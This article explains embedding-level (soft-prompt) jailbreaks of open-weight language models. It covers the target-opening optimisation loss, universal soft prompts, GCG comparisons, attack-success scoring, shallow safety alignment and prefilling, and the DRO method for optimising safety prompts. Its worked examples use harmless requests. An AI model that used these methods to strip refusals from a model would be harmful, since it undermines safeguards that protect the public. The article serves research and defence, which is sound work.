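# Embedding-level jailbreaks of language models: attack success and the quality of the answers

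## What embeddings are, how models refuse, and how attacks are scored

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are text, such as a role-play scenario or a string of odd characters after the question. An embedding-level jailbreak works on the numbers that the model converts its input into, and those numbers need not correspond to any text. The attacker needs a copy of the model, so the method applies to models that anyone can download. Researchers have studied it since 2023, partly as an attack and partly to learn what an openly released model can still produce despite its safety training. A known weakness is that a model that has stopped refusing may repeat itself or produce fluent sentences with no content, and some common scoring rules count both as successful attacks.

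### From a question to the next word

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The question "Why is the sky blue?" becomes six tokens, counting the question mark. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) stored as that token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per embedding, so the six tokens become about 4,600 numbers. Larger models use a few thousand numbers per token.

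*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps as mostly repeated addition. The model is a stack of layers, and at every position in the text, each layer adds two vectors to the one already there. One comes from attention, which gathers information from that position and earlier ones. The other comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only that position. The running total is called the hidden state. At "sky", it starts as the word's embedding, and the layers gradually add the information that the word is in a question beginning with "Why". They add nothing about "blue", because that word comes later.

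The hidden state at the last position decides how the reply begins. The model multiplies it by a second table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With h for the final hidden state, W for the unembedding matrix and LN for a rescaling step, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole operation in one line:

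p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only "The", "Because" and "Sky", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the first few words of a reply strongly influence the rest.

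### Where refusals come from

That computation does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers add the distinction later through safety training, which further adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in its tables and layers) using examples or ratings of good and bad replies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and notes that they often leave a model with a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines. The tokens that begin a refusal become likely after a harmful request, but the model may well still be able to answer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes current alignment methods as an after-the-fact repair of models already capable of generating harmful content.

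Models vary a great deal in how often they refuse harmful questions. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked eight open chat models 100 harmful questions and sampled 20 replies to each. Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, complied with none of the questions. OpenChat 3.5, which belonged to a group of models that mostly lacked such training, complied with 67%.

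A second influence is the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message. The operator of a commercial chat service writes it, or, for a downloaded model, whoever runs the model. The model turns the system prompt into embeddings like any other text, and attention carries its effect forward to the positions where the reply begins. A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts shift hidden states in a direction along which refusal becomes more likely. A helpfulness prompt here means a system prompt that asks for helpful answers and contains no safety instruction.

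### Optimising the input and leaving the model alone

Models are trained by gradient descent. A loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient gives the direction of change in the adjustable numbers that would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves them a small step in the opposite direction. These numbers are normally the weights, but the same procedure can adjust the input embeddings instead while the weights stay fixed.

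A toy example with invented numbers shows one step. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a researcher puts one extra vector in front of the question about the sky, hoping for a reply in French that begins with "Parce". The vector starts at (0.40, −0.10), the embedding of "tea", and "Parce" has a probability of 0.20. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient at this point is (−2.0, 1.0). Subtracting one tenth of the gradient moves the vector to (0.60, −0.20). To a first approximation, the loss falls by 0.5, which multiplies the probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and raises it to 0.33. The new vector is no longer the embedding of "tea", and it need not be the embedding of any other word.

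A sequence of vectors optimised this way is called a soft prompt, and its ordinary use is benign. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a retrained copy for each, so they placed a few trainable vectors before the text and updated nothing else. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. At that model size, this method, prompt tuning, performed as well as retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The researchers mostly could not interpret the learned vectors, except that those started from the names of the answer categories usually still had those names as their nearest vocabulary words. In an embedding-level attack, the attacker uses the same technique to optimise the input embeddings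 until the model stops refusing.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), a frozen model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single optimised input vector. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that, on three Llama models, some vectors enabled the model to predict 99% of the tokens correctly when it was given the true preceding text. When the models had to generate the text on their own, they reproduced less than 1% of the passage, because errors at the first and second tokens disrupted everything after them.

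Requiring perfect reproduction fixed that fault but revealed another. With such a vector in the input, the models lost some accuracy on multiple-choice tests and nearly all of it on tests where they had to generate an answer, even when the input also included the original passage. An optimiser can therefore hit its target text exactly while damaging most of the model's other abilities. The parallel with jailbreaks is loose, because a vector that encodes a thousand words must hold far more information than one that only has to make the model start by agreeing. Still, the result is a reason to read the whole answer and not only its opening.

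### A finite list of tokens against a continuous space

Someone who attacks with text has to choose tokens from the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 10^47 possible combinations, and plain gradient descent can't search them because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Soft prompts remove this obstacle. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, describes them as converting a discrete search for the best prompt into a continuous one.

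The best-known token-level attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper. It appends a suffix to the request and improves it by swapping tokens. At each step, it uses the gradient to guess which swaps will help, tests a number of them on the model and keeps the best. When optimised separately for each request, GCG suffixes succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The search is slow, taking 20 minutes for one prompt on a model with 7 billion weights, according to Mazeika and colleagues.

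The slower search produces text, which an attacker can also try on other models. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes optimised on open models against commercial models of the time. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. An optimised embedding can't be transferred this way, because its numbers only have meaning relative to the weights of the model that produced the gradient, and a chat window doesn't accept embeddings as input.

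*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an embedding-level attacker has complete access to a model's weights and activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model on their own hardware. A customer who sends text to a commercial service cannot submit vectors or compute gradients. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or leave out the filters that a commercial operator would put around it. Embedding attacks therefore matter for open-weight models mainly to the extent that they take fewer resources than retraining or reveal more about what the model can still do.

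### The test requests

Three collections of harmful requests recur in this research.

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 520 short instructions in the version that later studies use (the original paper gives 500), and according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) its creators alone decided what counted as harmful and reported no check of agreement between raters.
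- MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, mostly phrased as questions, covering ten kinds of harmful intent.
- HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 of them text and 110 with images, and comes with a fixed scoring procedure.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which an attack works. Mazeika and colleagues define it through a function c that looks at a response and the behaviour the attacker wanted, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over N attempts,

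ASR = (1/N) × the sum of c(response, request)

The arithmetic is trivial and everything depends on c. An ASR of 90% means little until one knows which c produced it.

Keyword scoring returns 1, meaning the attack succeeded, if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has thirteen entries, including "Sorry", "OpenAI" and "legally", so a helpful answer that contains the word "legally" would count as a refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses thirty phrases and also requires a response of at least ten characters. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) the minimum is fifty, a threshold that the paper describes as unvalidated. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing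 the permitted length of the reply could change ASR by up to 30% under this kind of matching. Studies still use keyword scoring because it takes little computation, which helps when there are many responses to label, such as the about 215,000 in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation*.

In judge scoring, a language model reads the request and the whole response and classifies the response as harmful or not. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model as the judge and tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as a response that refuses at first and then complies, or a random harmless paragraph. The judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* assigns one of four labels (harmful, partial, refusal or confused), and the first two count as success. The "confused" label is useful for embedding attacks because they can produce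 incoherent output. Nobody had yet compared this judge with human raters.

Judges also make errors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, reports that the HarmBench judge's verdicts on the same saved outputs differed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it received the original request or the attacker's disguised version.

The difference between the two rules is easiest to see with a harmless example. Suppose a model had learned to refuse the question "How do I repot a cactus?", and an attack then made it give these invented responses. The judge in the table checks only whether the response attempts the task.

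| Response | Keyword scoring | Judge scoring | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to repot a cactus. Repotting is a process. The process of repotting is the process by which a cactus is repotted." | success | could go either way | fluent, on topic, empty |
| "Sure, here is how to repot a cactus: pot pot the pot pot pot" | success | failure | incoherent |
| "Sure! Lisbon is the capital of Portugal." | success | failure | correct, off topic |
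| "Sorry to hear it has outgrown its pot. Move it in spring to a slightly wider one with gritty soil, and wait a week before watering." | failure | success | useful |
| "Pack the new pot with wet clay and water the cactus every day." | success | success | clear, on topic, wrong |

Response quality covers all the faults in the last column. It includes whether a response is coherent, on topic, informative and correct. Keyword scoring measures none of these, and studies from 2024 onwards have measured how far its results differ from a judge's. The judge also counts the advice to use wet clay as a success. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately counted a clear attempt as a success even when its content is faulty, because they wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. To detect errors like the wet clay advice, an evaluator needs questions with known right answers.

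## 2023 to mid-2024: optimising embeddings towards an agreeing first sentence

The first embedding-level attacks on chat models targeted only the opening words of the reply, and the model generated the rest. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues described the method in October 2023 in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the paper is about machine learning researchers' habit of publishing defences that fail once others test them properly. Earlier work had mostly ignored attacks on embeddings because they don't work on commercial services, but Schwinn and colleagues pointed out that plenty of misuse, such as running fake accounts on social media, can be done with a good enough model that is free to download.

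### The target opening

Suppose again that a model had learned to refuse the question "How do I repot a cactus?". The attacker chooses a target opening, here "Sure, here is how to repot a cactus", and places a soft prompt in the input along with the question. The optimiser then adjusts the soft prompt's vectors until the model is likely to begin its reply with that opening. Write x for the request, e for the soft prompt and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and those tokens:

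L(e) = −[log p(y₁ | x, e) + log p(y₂ | x, e, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, e, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability of one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. As an example with invented probabilities, the target could be a shorter opening, "Here is how". The model is about to refuse, so "Here" has a probability of only 0.02. The next words are likely once a reply has begun with "Here", so "is" has a probability of 0.9 and "how" 0.8. The three terms are 3.91, 0.11 and 0.22, so the first word accounts for most of the loss of 4.24. If the optimiser raises the probability of "Here" to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.43, and the probability of the whole opening rises from 1.4% to 65%.

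The loss measures only how likely the model is to produce the opening sentence. A soft prompt that leads to sound advice about cacti therefore gets the same score as one that leads to nonsense such as "pot pot the pot", if both make the opening equally likely. This helps the attacker, who doesn't need an example of a harmful answer, only a sentence that agrees to give one.

Zou and colleagues had already used such openings as the target for GCG. The embedding version changes all the vectors at once and doesn't limit how far they move. Researchers attacking image classifiers normally keep the change too small for a person to notice, but that reason for a limit doesn't apply to embeddings, which no person looks at.

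Schwinn and colleagues triggered the agreeing response for 100% of the AdvBench requests they tried on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, after an average of about nine passes through the model. They reported that GCG and similar attacks were several orders of magnitude slower. The paper does not separately measure the quality of the text after the agreeing opening.

### One request or many

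Schwinn and colleagues released a fuller study in February 2024 and revised its experiments for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that December. It distinguishes attacks by how many requests they are fitted to. An individual attack minimises L(e) for one request, and the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for the next one. A universal attack looks for a single soft prompt that works on a whole set of N requests by minimising the average loss:

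L_universal(e) = (1/N) × [L₁(e) + L₂(e) + … + L_N(e)]

Here Lᵢ is the loss for the i-th request, measured against that request's own target opening. Researchers can then test the finished soft prompt on requests that were not used in the optimisation.

An individual soft prompt can in principle encode the exact words of its one target sentence, and the experiments on cramming passages into vectors showed how much text a single vector can hold. A universal soft prompt has to suit many openings, so it is more likely to lower the loss by making the model agree in general, which is closer to what the attacker wants.

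Replacing each optimised vector of either type with the nearest token in the vocabulary did not produce an effective text attack. However, when Llama 2 was given a universal soft prompt, it wrote ordinary text jailbreaks for requests outside the optimisation set, which it generally declined to do without the soft prompt. These jailbreaks reached an attack success rate of 43.6% with 200 attempts per request.

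### Why an agreeing start carries the rest of the reply

The method assumes that a model that starts to agree is likely to stay in that "mode", as Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2023. They cited Zou and colleagues, whose attacked models had gone on to write whole paragraphs. In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and leaves those of later tokens much as they were, which they called shallow safety alignment.

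Training might settle there because lowering the probability of the first token is enough to make a harmful answer unlikely. The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these were 0.4 and 0.5 before safety training, giving the answer a probability of 0.2. Training can reduce this to 0.0005 by cutting the first probability to 0.001 and leaving the second alone. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but if an attacker gets the first token into place by some other means, the rest still has a probability of 0.5.

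Qi and colleagues compared the 7-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models they were built from. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The chat models' refusals nearly all began the same way. Llama 2 Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions. The base models gave harmful replies to 68.6% (Llama 2) and 85.4% (Gemma) of them. When the researchers made each base model's reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, so a few opening words were enough to make a model without safety training behave almost like one with it.

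They also measured how far the chat model's next-token probabilities were from the base model's at each position in prewritten harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

The most direct test of how much the opening matters is prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of the instructions, compared with almost none normally. With forty tokens, the figure was 57.0%. The opening therefore has a large effect, but even with forty tokens, more than two in five replies did not count as harmful. These openings came from real harmful answers, so the longer ones gave the model more harmful content to continue from than a sentence of agreement would.

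A soft prompt stays in the input throughout the reply, and attention can draw on it at every later position, whereas prefilled words influence the rest of the reply as text the model has apparently already written. This difference might partly explain why embedding attacks had higher success rates than prefilling, although the studies used different requests and scoring rules.

Qi and colleagues traced the shallowness to the training data. Nobody writing example replies starts a harmful answer and then refuses halfway through. Training that rewards or penalises the model's own replies doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the text that would be penalised. To test this, they trained Llama 2 Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to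 preserve its other behaviour. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%, and that of GCG on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

That is good evidence that shallow training helped cause the weakness. But GCG, the tested attack most similar to an embedding attack, still worked on about a fifth of requests, and an embedding attack can search more options because it isn't limited to real tokens.

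Later work found more information about harm deep in a reply and better ways to intervene there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. The hidden states at these markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the reply had run. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages lowered the probability of unsafe tokens well past the opening. Averaged over three models, the effect between the 20th and 100th tokens was about 2.7 times as strong as with standard training.

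### The 2024 experiments

The February version of the study by Schwinn and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion weights each on AdvBench. Llama 2 Chat is the hardest test of the four, because Vicuna is a chat model with less safety training, the Mistral model was the base release, and LlamaGuard is a classifier built to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

The researchers checked the output twenty times during each optimisation. In their cumulative success rate, a request counts as answered if any of the twenty outputs succeeds. They also reported stricter figures based on a single output, which was the first agreeing one for individual attacks and the final one for universal attacks. The table gives percentages for the longest soft prompt they tried. For these results, they optimised the universal soft prompts on the same requests they then scored.

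| Model | Individual, any output | Individual, first agreeing output | Universal, any output | Universal, final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 100 | 68.5 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| LlamaGuard | 100 | 95.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| Mistral | 99.4 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Vicuna | 97.9 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 71.2 |

With shorter soft prompts, the individual attacks also reached 100% on Mistral and 99.4% on Vicuna under the cumulative rule, where one successful output is enough. On Llama 2 Chat, the success rate changes by more than thirty percentage points depending on the rule. The cumulative rule suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model can ever produce a harmful answer. For an attacker who has to find the one good output among twenty, the 100% figure leaves out the work of finding it.

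The February figures also come from keyword scoring, which the researchers acknowledged makes errors. For the December version, they switched to HarmBench requests and the HarmBench judge. Under the cumulative rule, individual attacks again reached 100% success on every model. These models now included two trained specifically to resist attacks and a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the only large model in the study. An attack took between one and two seconds on average, compared with more than 200 seconds for each of the four token-level methods. Each scored reply ran for 100 tokens past the target opening, about a paragraph, so the results don't show whether longer answers would have stayed coherent.

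Universal soft prompts also worked on new requests. In the February version, soft prompts optimised on a quarter of AdvBench got at least one successful output from Llama 2 Chat for 98.5% to 100% of the remaining requests, depending on the prompt's length. The final output was successful for 66.9% to 89.7% of them. In the December version, with half of the HarmBench requests held back, the success rate for Llama 2 Chat was 91.6%.

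To compare the attack with fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful conversations and reached a success rate of 88.8%. The universal attack reached 93.6% in the February version and 91.6% in December, using less memory and no harmful conversations. This small lead is weak evidence that the attack is more effective, because the comparison covers one model and the fine-tuning figure is the same in both versions even though the requests and the scoring had changed. The evidence that the attack needs less computation is stronger. Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a reply the most, so the two approaches seem to exploit the same weakness.

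These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of them are small by current standards. More recent tests of defences have not reversed the result. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tested embedding attacks against several kinds of protective training, with a language model as judge, and found that attacks that could change every number in the embeddings essentially always succeeded.

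### Signs that the answers were poor

Schwinn and colleagues had already noted in their 2023 paper that the model sometimes "derails" and starts repeating the same phrase. In one of their printed examples, the reply turns after a few sentences into a single word repeated line after line. Another is grammatical throughout but keeps repeating the same paragraph with small changes. All the printed examples, good and bad, came from optimisations that ran far longer than the roughly nine passes an average attack needed. The researchers expected a small fix to be enough, such as an extra loss term to penalise unnatural output.

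By 2024, Schwinn and colleagues had made the quality of the generated text an explicit criterion, listing "utility" alongside success rate and speed as a property that an attack on open-weight models should have. They considered it unclear whether a model could still write sensibly when its input contained vectors that match no words.

In 2023 they sometimes optimised every vector in the prompt, but their 2024 attacks more cautiously left the request's own embeddings unchanged and optimised only the added soft prompt. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) attributes to them the warning that optimising the input directly can cause overfitting and more repetition. Overfitting here means that the vectors fit the target opening so closely that they damage everything the model writes after it. The danger seems to have been smaller than people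 thought, since *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) later altered the request's own embeddings on four models and found that the embeddings kept their meaning.

The gap between the cumulative and final scores points to the same problem. For Vicuna, the universal attack succeeded at some point on 97.7% of requests, but the final output succeeded on only 71.2%. For many requests, the optimiser found a working soft prompt and then replaced it with one that failed, while still optimising for lower loss.

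A related experiment used questions with known answers to test a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Longer soft prompts produced fewer correct answers, and the largest changes to the embeddings were associated with less natural text and lower success. The researchers concluded that embedding attacks are prone to overfitting their objective.

On harmful requests, however, their measure of text quality improved under the attack. They computed the perplexity of each reply, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. They expected the attack to raise perplexity and were surprised that it fell on every model. They treated low perplexity as a mark of good text, but repetitive text is also easy to predict, so the drop is compatible with either fluent answers or empty ones.

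A classifier also scored the replies for toxic language. Llama 2 Chat and Mistral produced significantly more toxic text under attack, but Vicuna did not. On Llama 2 Chat, soft prompts with a lower loss gave more toxic replies, so fitting the opening moved the whole reply in the intended direction, at least on average. The classifier mainly detects explicit language, though, so it would give an insult a high score but might give calm, accurate instructions for something dangerous a low one. The scores also don't show whether a reply answers the request.

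To find likely successes, the researchers filtered for replies with low perplexity and high toxicity, then printed three of them chosen at random. One of these replies answers a different request from the one the user made. The researchers also say in the limitations section that they did not check whether answers were correct, or whether aiming at an agreeing opening makes a model hallucinate more.

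### Overfitting and random output: the clipped-inputs paper

In July 2024, *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* addressed bad output directly. Its attack leaves out the request. In the cactus example, the input would contain only optimised vectors, and the topic would come entirely from the target opening. The experiments used a Llama model with 7 billion weights.

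The researchers sorted the replies into five groups:

- random output, meaning incoherent text
- repetition
- fluent text unrelated to the target
- a target opening followed by a refusal
- a target opening followed by relevant further information

They count only the last group as jailbreaks. To pass their automatic scoring, a reply had to begin with the target opening, contain no phrase from a list of refusals, and have repeats as no more than half of the tokens after the opening. This is stricter than keyword scoring and would reject "pot pot the pot", but it doesn't test relevance. A reply that opened with the promise to explain repotting and then described Lisbon could pass.

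They recorded success at fixed points during the optimisation, which shows a decline that a cumulative score would hide. With the longest input they tried, which contained only optimised vectors, success fell from 72% at the first checkpoint to 18% at the last, after ten times as many steps. With a single vector, it rose from 68% to 88%. A long input gives the optimiser many more numbers to adjust, and adjusting them apparently improved the fit to the answer's opening at the expense of the rest of the answer.

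Their suggested explanation is that a model can only interpret inputs from certain regions of the embedding space. The embeddings of real tokens occupy a limited region. Vectors drawn at random from outside it tend to produce random output, and vectors that a long optimisation has pushed out tend to produce repetition. The researchers therefore clipped the inputs. After each step, they moved any number outside a set range around the vocabulary's average back to the edge of that range. This raised success at the last checkpoint from 62% to 83% for an input of medium length. For a single vector, a narrow range cut success from 88% to 8%, presumably because one vector has to move a long way to produce a whole sentence.

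The improvement from clipping supports the idea that distance from ordinary embeddings does harm, but the test used only one small model and a rule that can't tell relevant text from irrelevant. An attack also doesn't need to move far from ordinary embeddings when the input contains the request. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the optimiser started from the embeddings of a real request and had no limit, yet the successful vectors ended up with almost the same length and direction as the originals.

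## January 2024: safety prompts and the direction of refusal

Optimisation can also target a model's hidden states instead of a specific output sentence. Zheng and colleagues did this in January 2024 to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), came from an attempt to explain why safety prompts work.

### What a safety prompt changes

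Safety prompts may work because models are poor at telling harmful queries from harmless ones and the prompt helps them do so. Or models may already be able to tell them apart but answer anyway, and the prompt makes them more likely to refuse. If the prompt only encouraged refusal, models would also refuse some harmless queries, which should not happen if it improved recognition.

To find out which explanation was right, Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless queries that were otherwise alike. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a sturdy bridge and how to construct a false story to deceive people. They dropped any pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful queries, averaging 14.0 tokens, and 100 harmless ones, averaging 13.8.

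They gave these queries to eight chat models with 7 billion weights each, first with no safety prompt and then with each of three: the official Llama 2 prompt, a shortened version of it and Mistral's official prompt. For every query, they recorded the top layer's hidden state at the last input token, from which the model computes the first word of its reply. They then plotted the hidden states along their first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which the states vary most.

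Without a safety prompt, a straight line already separated most of the harmful queries from the harmless ones, and adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. All three prompts moved both kinds of query in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often. Zheng and colleagues therefore concluded that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse overall, rather than better at recognising harmful queries.

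The evidence for the rejection comes mostly from plots. The two plotted components account for about 55% of the variation in Llama 2 Chat's hidden states but only 23% in CodeLlama's. The researchers also plotted the next four components and found no better separation, but none of these plots would have shown a small improvement spread over many dimensions.

The models' replies fit the same conclusion. The table gives percentages of queries, with and without the official Llama 2 safety prompt.

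| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, safety prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
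| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A query appears to count as complied with if any of its twenty sampled replies complied, and as refused if any refused, so the figures are higher than the corresponding shares of individual replies. For example, Vicuna's 21% comes from 59 complying replies out of 2,000.

Llama 2 Chat refused all of these harmful queries without the safety prompt, so adding the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless queries, from 4% to 21%. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal for some models. Mistral Instruct 0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful queries with the shortened prompt, compared with 20% with the full one.

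More than two years later, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) concluded that system prompts affect a model's general tendency to refuse (bias) more than they affect how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability).

### From a hidden state to a refusal probability

DRO turns the plots into a formula that predicts refusal. Let x be the hidden state at the last input token. The first step reduces its thousands of numbers to a few:

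g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

The vector a centres the data, and the columns of V are the leading principal components. Zheng and colleagues kept four, although the last two contributed almost nothing. The second step is a logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of these numbers to the measured share of refusals for each query:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The vector w is the estimated refusal direction. Moving g(x) along w raises the predicted probability of refusal, and moving it at right angles to w does not change that probability.

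An invented example with two components shows how a safety prompt can change the predicted probability of refusal. Let w = (2, 1) and b = −1. A harmful query at (1.5, 0.5) has a score f of 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a predicted probability of refusal of 0.92. A harmless query at (−1, 0.5) has a score of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. If a safety prompt shifts both points by (0.5, 0.2), both scores rise by 1.2, to 3.7 and −1.3, and the probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.21.

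Before rounding, the same shift raises the probability of refusal by about 5 percentage points for the harmful query and about 14 for the harmless one, because the model was already almost certain to refuse the harmful query. Llama 2 Chat's results have the same pattern, with no room for improvement on harmful queries and many more refusals of harmless ones.

 

### Optimising the safety prompt

DRO tries to replace the uniform shift with one that depends on the query. It starts from the embeddings of an ordinary written safety prompt and treats them as a soft prompt, with the model's weights fixed. Write x₀ for a query's hidden state under the original safety prompt, x_θ for its hidden state under the optimised one, and Δ for the change in refusal score, f(x_θ) − f(x₀). Each query has a label l, which is 1 if the query is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. With σ for the logistic function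 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one query is

L_r = −l · log σ(Δ) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

For a harmful query, the loss is just the first term, which falls as the refusal score rises, and for a harmless query it is just the second, which falls as the score drops. At the start, Δ is 0, so the loss is 0.69 for either kind of query.

With the safety prompt added, the harmful query in the example has a score of 3.7 and the harmless one has a score of −1.3. Suppose the optimiser moves the harmful query by a further (0.8, 0.4) and the harmless one by (−0.8, −0.4). The scores change by +2 and −2, and each loss falls to 0.13. The probability of refusal is then above 0.99 for the harmful query and about 0.04 for the harmless one, which is lower than it was without a safety prompt. If the harmless query had moved towards refusal by the same amount, its loss would have risen to 2.13.

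The same vectors precede every query, so the optimiser has to find vectors whose effect depends on the query. This is only possible because the model already processes harmful and harmless queries differently. A second loss, L_h, is meant to preserve that difference. It has the same form as the first but uses a predictor of harmfulness instead of refusal.

Neither loss places any limit on the rest of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state had three dimensions and the refusal predictor used only the first two. Moving it by (0.8, 0.4, 0) or by (0.8, 0.4, 3) would give the same refusal score, but the second movement could destroy whatever information the third dimension held. DRO therefore adds a regulariser, a penalty on changes in the dimensions that g ignores:

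L_U = ‖Uᵀ(x_θ − x₀)‖² / n

The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span those remaining dimensions, and n is the total number of dimensions. In the example, L_U is 0 for the first movement and 3²/3 = 3 for the second. The full objective is L_r + L_h + βL_U, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

This objective requires only labelled queries, not example replies, and Zheng and colleagues trained on the 200 they had already collected. The optimised vectors stayed close to their starting values. For 18 of the 24 optimised prompts, the nearest vocabulary tokens were exactly those of the original text, so changes too small to correspond to different words were enough to alter the models' behaviour.

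### Results, and what the regulariser protects

Zheng and colleagues tested the optimised prompts on MaliciousInstruct and the first 100 requests in AdvBench, which differ in form and content from the training queries. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, which gives the tested model ordinary instructions and has a language model compare each reply with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The table gives averages over the eight models, with the official Llama 2 safety prompt as the starting point.

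| Condition | AdvBench, complied | MaliciousInstruct, complied | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 49.4 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Original safety prompt | 10.3 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 6.8 | 5.0 | 56.3 |
| DRO | 1.4 | 1.6 | 63.5 |
| DRO without the regulariser | 1.0 | 1.5 | 52.6 |

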